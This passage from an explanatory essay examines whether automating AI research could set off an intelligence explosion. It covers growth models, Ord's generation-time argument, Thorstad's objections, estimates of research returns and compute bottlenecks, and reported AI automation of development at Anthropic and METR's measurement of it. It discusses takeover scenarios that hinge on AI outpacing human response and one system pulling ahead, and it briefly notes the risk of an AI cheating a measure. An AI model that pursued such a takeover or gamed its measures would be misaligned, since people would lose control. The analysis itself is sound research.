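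The returns to research effort and the growth exponent both cross 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns are 1.5 and the growth exponent is 1.2. Mistakenly using 1.5 as the exponent in the simple equation would make the curve turn vertical after 3.4 times the first doubling time, instead of the correct 7.7 times.

Economists prefer λ/β because they can estimate it without finding λ and β separately. If research input and efficiency have both grown exponentially for a long time, λ/β is the ratio of their growth rates. But this ratio shows only whether progress accelerates, not how sharply. The growth exponent is p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r), where r is λ/β. If r is 1.5 and λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. With the same r but no duplicated effort, so that λ is 1, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long. Forecasting the date of runaway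 growth therefore requires an estimate of λ as well.

### Two worked cases

In the first case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so p is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. The doubling times add up to about 7.7 times the first one (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ...), and the curve turns vertical at that point. In the second case, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so p is 0.9. Each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last, and the curve never turns vertical.

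The table shows how many months each case needs if the first doubling takes one month, with steady exponential growth for comparison.

| Efficiency has grown | p = 0.9 | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 times | 13.9 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 million times | 41.5 | 19.9 | 7.2 |
| 1 billion times | 96.7 | 29.9 | 7.6 |

The two cases stay less than a month apart over the first tenfold gain in efficiency. With only that much data and ordinary measurement error, an observer could hardly tell which curve the system was on. A millionfold gain takes seven months in one case and three and a half years in the other.

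The case with p = 0.9 counts as a fizzle in these models, yet efficiency grows about 500-fold in its first year. How alarming a fizzle would be depends mainly on the first doubling time. Forethought also uses one month as an illustration, reasoning that software efficiency now doubles about every six months and that full automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce. If the first doubling took a year instead, every figure in the table would be twelve times as large.

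In the calculations, λ and β also stay constant while efficiency grows a thousand or a million times. Forethought defends this assumption with evidence from other technologies. In many industries, each doubling of cumulative production has cut the cost per item by a roughly constant percentage, and for transistors and solar panels the pattern has held for decades. This evidence is indirect because it concerns production more than research. Forethought concedes that a mistake here could overturn its whole analysis.

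### Loops that take time

Ord argued in August 2026 that the standard equation makes a vertical curve look easier to reach than it is. In dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but this is a side effect of raising A to a power. If the rate of progress is A × log(A) instead, growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the number of digits in A grows exponentially. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the curve never becomes vertical. Progress could follow this second equation if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues, perhaps because they learn a little from one another.

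One can test any continuous equation of this kind for a singularity by adding up the time each small gain takes, all the way to infinity. If the total is finite, the curve reaches infinity in that time. By this test, only a narrow band of equations gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. More importantly, Ord points out that this band becomes much wider once the model allows for the time each round of improvement takes.

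An AI company trains a model, uses it in research, and then trains another. The time each round of this loop takes is the generation time. Suppose that capability, A, starts at 1 and each round adds A<sup>2</sup> to it. A then goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. In the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, with time measured in generations, A goes to infinity at the end of the first generation, when the version with rounds has only reached 2. In the version with rounds, A is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds have happened and each added a finite amount.

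A singularity is possible in such a model only if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that the curve turns vertical if two conditions hold, and only then:

1. The generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
2. The gains from all the rounds together have no upper limit. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

His example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... adds up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in the model. Both conditions hold, since infinitely many rounds fit into the four years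 and speed doubles in each round.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity does not require an exponential speed-up. If the machines of the nth generation are n<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first, the rounds still take a finite time in total. If they are only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

Greatly exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord compares a loop in which A multiplies by 2<sup>A</sup> every round with one that adds only 1/n in round n. The first grows far faster per round, but it never reaches a singularity if its generation time shrinks as 1/n. The second does reach one if its generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>. The curve becomes vertical almost entirely because the rounds get shorter.

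In Solomonoff's model of a singularity, the tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. Someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in each of those periods. Software loops can be much quicker. Forethought suggests that more efficient algorithms could shorten each training run, so that each new model arrives sooner than the last. Ord accepts that this could work for a while but expects the time between models to reach a minimum. He notes that an AI can redesign the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model, within seconds. But that improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out soon unless the model also improved.

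Research may be better described as continuous than as a sequence of separate rounds, because a company has many overlapping projects and makes small improvements every day. Ord considers a continuous model in which progress today depends on the capability that AI had some fixed time ago. Overlapping projects make progress smoother but do not remove this delay. The continuous model cannot produce a singularity either, because over any period as long as the delay, the rate of progress depends on a level of capability that AI has already reached, and therefore stays finite.

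If generation times have a minimum, one should expect growth without a singularity, even if each round brings much larger gains than the last. Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round would instead improve AI by about the same percentage. In that case, the growth rate rises while automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate than before, and it finally levels off as the possible improvements run out.

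In Solomonoff's model, growth remains very fast even if no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years, as before, and from then on speed doubles every month, so it increases about 4,000-fold in the following year. Ord makes a similar point about a much milder case, in which AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Society would then have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

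The takeover story therefore requires AI to improve faster than people can respond, and fast exponential growth might be enough for that, without a singularity. The theorem does weaken the case for the fastest versions, such as Vinge's prediction of a new era within a day or two. Such a leap seems almost inevitable on a vertical curve only because the model lets the rounds become infinitely short. A leap within days would require either a loop that takes hours or less, or a single round with an enormous gain, like Sable's night of computation. Anyone who proposes one of these has to argue for it separately.

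Accelerating growth is also weaker evidence of a coming singularity than the standard equation suggests. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but the curve would never become vertical. Measurements alone cannot show whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on how the system behaves at levels it has not yet reached. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

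### Efficiency is not intelligence

The equation with L = CA describes a growing number of AI researchers, all as clever as the first. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. Researchers model efficiency because they can measure it, but they do not agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so where that helped more than improving efficiency.

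Forethought tries to include intelligence in the model by counting any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. This works as a definition, but most of the available measurements are of efficiency, and they may be a poor guide to how hard it is to make AI cleverer.

The gap matters because the second half of the scenario requires a system that far exceeds the best people at strategy and molecular engineering, not just plentiful AI researchers. A million times as many competent AI researchers might produce such a system, but the equations do not show that they would. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would give current kinds of AI every skill. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on tasks without such a check.

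The people who build these models do not expect anything to become infinite either. They use a hyperbola to describe the early stages of growth, much as biologists use an exponential curve for bacteria in a dish, which stops fitting once the dish fills up. The model must have broken down by the date at which the curve turns vertical. Ord lists several things that could end the growth earlier, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world.

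Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. An intelligence explosion as they define it may well be impossible, but this is no evidence against one in the ordinary sense, in which years of progress happen within months.

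Some measures could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. The average time between a system's mistakes, for example, becomes infinite once its accuracy reaches 100 percent. Ord warns that the widely used time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, behaves somewhat like this. It measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks tested, but it might still be worse than people at others.

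In practice, the limit on improvement may matter as much as the growth exponent. If software can become only ten times more efficient, the two worked cases reach that limit within a month of each other. The exponent makes a large difference only if software can become a thousand times more efficient or better.

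## Do diminishing returns and bottlenecks stop the loop?

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that AI research gets harder as it advances, and that some of the work takes time no matter who does it. They disagree about whether a growing number of AI systems doing this research would overcome these obstacles. Philosophers have argued mostly from the history of other technologies, while economists have tried to measure AI research itself, with very little data.

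### Thorstad's case for doubt

Some versions of the scenario assume extreme growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt such growth. The first is that such an unlikely claim needs very strong evidence, and a period of rapid growth is not enough because such periods often end. A famous 1960 model, for example, projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

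Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because research effort grew eighteenfold. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in who works on it.

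The chip figures are weaker evidence against the loop than they look. Over those 43 years, chips went through about 21 doublings and research effort about four, so the returns to research effort, r, were roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1. (The effort includes equipment as well as people, so the figure for labour alone would be lower.) Better chips did not do the research, so companies had to keep hiring people, and progress did not run away. Research productivity can therefore fall a long way without stopping an intelligence explosion, if the workforce grows faster than productivity falls.

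Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is correct, but it limits the speed-up rather than preventing it, and a tenfold speed-up would still be an upheaval. He also points to physical limits. Chips overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits mainly affect hardware. People or AI systems could still write better software for existing chips, though fixed hardware must eventually limit what software can do.

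His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on the usual measures. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, and hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. But linear gains on one scale, such as the Elo rating, can be exponential on another, and they can also drastically change what a system can do. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

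### What Chalmers and Bostrom offered as evidence

Thorstad is most persuasive when he examines the arguments for sustained growth. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers based one such argument on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker could then build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. To support the thesis, Chalmers compared Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design abilities was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

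Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it is no evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. The example also concerns the ability to design machines, which is different from intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. In the growth equations, Chalmers assumed that the exponent never falls below 1, which is the point in dispute.

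Bostrom gave more detailed reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three describe plausible gains. Engineers might simplify a computer emulation of a brain, let an AI absorb a large library, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such gains could come quickly at first, but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce an explosion. Bostrom also suggests that there could be a single decisive software insight, or a shift to general reasoning that the AI can apply to itself. These two reasons seem to Thorstad to restate the hope of an explosion without adding evidence.

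To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom also had to assume that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought fit the history of hardware and software. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, given the eighteenfold rise in chip research, and that hardware capacity is a poor stand-in for intelligence. Without this assumption, Bostrom's model gives no reason to expect hyperbolic growth.

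Thorstad's arguments concern growth over many orders of magnitude. He concedes that diminishing returns may be no serious threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent philosophical criticism of the hypothesis, rejects the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but defends as credible the idea that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety. The takeover scenarios depend more on this smaller claim than on a singularity, although the versions with new molecular technology still require a very large jump.

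### How fast the returns diminish

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue for that smaller claim. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can start using an improved model almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build.

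Their argument starts with the size of the workforce. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. Models have used about half a million tokens on tasks that would take a researcher a working day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models, the chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The figure could be anywhere between 2 million and 200 million.

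Better software enlarges this workforce, and r determines whether progress then keeps speeding up or fades. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides the main estimates of r. It uses historical data from three subfields of AI research to compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research labour, measured by the number of different people who had published in each subfield. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Forethought looked at several areas of computer science and also concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

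Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Chan and colleagues calculate that with these values, under full automation, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the present pace, so progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The calculation also assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress.

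The projection depends on more than r. Its λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years with a λ of 1 and about three with a λ of 0.6. The speed-up also requires that software can become about 360 times more efficient in the original calculation, or about a million times more efficient if λ is 0.6. However, the calculation leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers join the work, which could make the first doubling much shorter than 4.5 months.

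*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, gives a reason to expect a low λ. It predicts AI will become central to AI development, but repetition and friction will increase as companies put more agents on a problem. If so, λ would fall as the workforce grows, and an estimate based on today's much smaller research community would be too high.

The evidence for r is thin. The 90 percent credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies entirely above 1. Counting authors is a crude measure of research because it misses contributors from neighbouring fields and may include people who did not contribute. The data also come from years in which computing power grew very fast. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings large gains only at large scale, so some of the progress attributed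 to better software may have required more chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

Other errors may have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. But even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one exceptional one. If so, gains in capability would help research more than these estimates assume. The central estimates favour acceleration, but a value below 1 would not be surprising.

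### Can more thinking replace more chips?

An idea for a better algorithm usually needs testing, and tests use computing power. If AI companies had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, the researchers might design better experiments and learn more from each one. Economists would then call labour and computing power substitutes. Or the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use the chips, which would make the two complements.

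The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace chips. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more labour can raise research effort without limit. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips limits research effort however much labour there is. If both inputs are equally important at the start and σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double research effort. If σ is 0.9, the ceiling is about 500 times the starting level, so a large temporary speed-up is still possible, although getting near the ceiling would take an enormous workforce.

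Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for runaway growth depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and λ must exceed β. If σ is below 1, growth can run away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

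They then estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards computing power, then computing power and researchers are probably substitutes. Under the simpler version of the model, the data showed such a shift, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

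The other version measures experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the latest models. Because those models have grown enormously, the cost of an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as they would if they could not replace experiments with staff. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

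The two results therefore differ because they make different assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. More efficient software doesn't remove the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for full-size models in the same proportion. It would help to learn to predict from small experiments what will work at large scale. Researchers can already do this to some extent, and Chan and colleagues think better methods are plausible.

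The data can't settle the question. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, a company can run the same number of full-size experiments every year, which is a serious weakness in a study of how companies trade experiments against staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. They suggest that companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, perhaps with AI agents as the labour to save money.

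### Data, and skills that are hard to check

The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Companies already rely increasingly on data that models produce, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an attempt worked. Chan and colleagues think this approach may suit AI research too, since an agent can make a change and see whether training improves. In biology, feedback from experiments is slower, noisier and more expensive.

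In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues that data is less of an obstacle than it seems. He helped run a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. But the improvements in data came mainly from new ways to filter and generate text, and an automated researcher could do that work too. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that somebody must first turn a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't cheat on, and that this is most of the difficulty. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

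Even if Patel is right about AI research, other skills might not keep up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only narrow abilities to continue. AI might therefore become vastly better at optimising software and solving mathematical problems while improving only slowly in messier subjects for lack of data. That would not be enough for the takeover story, which also needs broad abilities. Spillovers could close the gap, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

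### Tasks that resist automation and work that takes time

AI will probably automate some parts of research long before others. Suppose running a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it reduces that process's use to zero, the model becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the part AI hasn't improved accounts for most of the computing power used. Progress then depends on whether AI can take over that part as well.

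Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation longest. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, gives the main theoretical answer to whether such bottlenecks would prevent an explosion. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could in principle cause one anyway. The tasks left to humans would have to shrink before they slowed the whole process.

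Two weak loops can also strengthen each other. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware speeds up its own progress by 0.6 percent and the other's by 0.5 percent. Neither would accelerate alone, because 0.6 is less than 1, but together the effects add up to 1.1 and both accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues add a similar loop through money, in which more capable AI earns more, its owners buy more chips and data, and these make AI more capable still. Such loops make eventual acceleration more likely, but they depend on factories, power stations and investors, so they fit a takeover that takes years better than one that takes weeks.

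Training time also delays software progress, since the largest runs can last three months or more. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues project, three months would bring about two and a half years of progress at today's rate, so a company's models would fall far behind its discoveries while it waited for each run to finish. The company could keep improving an existing model with further training, or use more efficient methods to shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. This delay illustrates Ord's point about generation time, and it is mainly an argument against an explosion within days.

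### How strong the loop is now

Estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop at present, when people still do much of it. They multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research, counting chips as well as people, which they put at about 1 because software efficiency, staff and chips have all been roughly tripling every year;
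- the gain in AI capability from more efficient software, which is about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score from many tests) for each doubling of efficiency;
- the extra research effort that a company gets from each additional point.

Acceleration becomes self-sustaining if the product passes 1, which would require each point on the index to raise research effort by about 15 percent. The best available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

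The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from their model. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's main reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, faster progress requires exponentially more money and chips, and there is no sign yet that progress is accelerating. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

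The 9 percent figure implies that the loop needs to strengthen by a factor of less than two, so Naam's estimate looks far more pessimistic. Most of the gap could come from one uncertain number, the factor by which AI raised research effort over those 16 points. If it were only 1.3 to 1.6 instead of 4, the same equation would give Naam's five to ten. A factor that low is not far-fetched, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would mean that the loop must become about three and a half to seven times stronger. All these gains are self-reported, and averages over more than a year hide any recent increase.

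Naam's claim that progress shows no acceleration has become harder to defend since he wrote it in September 2026. Smith reports that in November METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's progress had sped up from late 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The data are not public, and progress can speed up while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last.

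The loop could also be weak today and strong after full automation, because a given improvement in AI speeds up more of the work as people do less of it. If full automation made research effort grow in proportion to software efficiency, the product in the model would equal the returns to research alone. Cunningham and colleagues' value of about 1 would then put the loop at the threshold, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would put it above, and a serious shortage of chips for experiments would put it below. Naam's figure is therefore good evidence that no runaway process had begun by September 2026, but weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do all the research.

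### One leader or many

These estimates treat AI research as a single enterprise, but takeover stories usually depend on one system getting far ahead of all the others. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection that grew out of a 2008 blog exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) disagreed about whether this could happen. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued that new abilities come mostly from many small innovations, which spread through trade, copying and the movement of staff, so a project that relied on its own discoveries would miss nearly everything the rest of the world found out. He added that farming and industry had each made the world economy grow much faster without putting one small group in control of it.

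Yudkowsky replied that trade matters less when one side can improve its own mind. Humans gained an overwhelming advantage over chimpanzees through brain changes that they did not have to buy or share. An AI could likewise keep its improvements to itself and use each one to find the next. He also thought a gradual takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, because slightly stronger ones would make the loop fizzle out and slightly weaker ones would make it explode.

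The growth equations do not support that last argument, because curves with exponents slightly below and slightly above 1 diverge dramatically only after very large improvements. Limits on software, chips and training time make gradual outcomes more likely still. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a strong loop that can continue through very large improvements.

Hanson's picture fits the present industry better. Several companies build models of similar ability, and an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite puts openly available models four months behind the best closed ones. But as Ord points out, the same delay leaves rivals further behind when progress is faster. If progress became ten times as fast and rivals stayed four months behind, they would lack advances that now take more than three years. Whether a leader could keep such an advantage depends on how quickly others can copy its methods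 or steal its models, and on how soon it reaches limits that let them catch up.

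## How far AI has automated its own development

No company has yet handed all of its research to AI, but some now report how much of the work AI does. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

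### What the companies count

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company approved for its codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The 80 percent figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and the remainder includes code generated by other software. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

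A person may still have decided what that code should do, so in September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a measure of who leads the work. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

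By August, AI led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none was fully autonomous. Claude did the grading, so the result depends on how well a model can judge its own role. Staff also probably handed over the easiest tasks first, in which case the remaining 74 percent will be harder to automate.

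OpenAI and Google have given vaguer accounts. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and that agents help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Neither statement includes an estimate of how AI use has affected the speed of research. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

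AI systems do best when someone else has set the goal and the method of scoring. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another test, Claude agents worked on the safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the baseline and the best achievable score. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, although their result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

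AI models do less well at choosing a research direction. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge, with hindsight, whether their suggestions were better than the researcher's choice. In April 2026 the best model's suggestions were judged better 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a harder test, in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the experimental set-up, but they did not abandon approaches that had obviously failed.

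### METR's measurement of the pace

A company can hand most of its coding to AI without its models improving any faster. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

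METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may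 have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic had not released, each of which METR dated from the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. However, Anthropic had a rather slow period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

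METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought that other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. The 80 percent figure is a judgment, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI by itself has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

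Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Since the public analysis is consistent with any figure from 1.1 to 2.9, readers who accept a figure near 2 are relying partly on METR's judgment of redacted data.

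Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI, so it matters whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above 2. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. METR read the private version of the same report and calculated from one of its leading indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

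### Eight times the code, twice the progress

The published speed-ups range from less than 2 to 12, mainly because they measure different things.

| Speed-up | Source of the estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Anthropic's code records | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 |
| 4 times | Poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 (median) | Their own output with Mythos Preview against no AI |
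| 12 times | Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 (average) | Speed at their own work with and without the best internal model |
| 2 times | METR | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, October 2026 against March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 1.7 times | Lifland and colleagues | The part of METR's speed-up due to AI |

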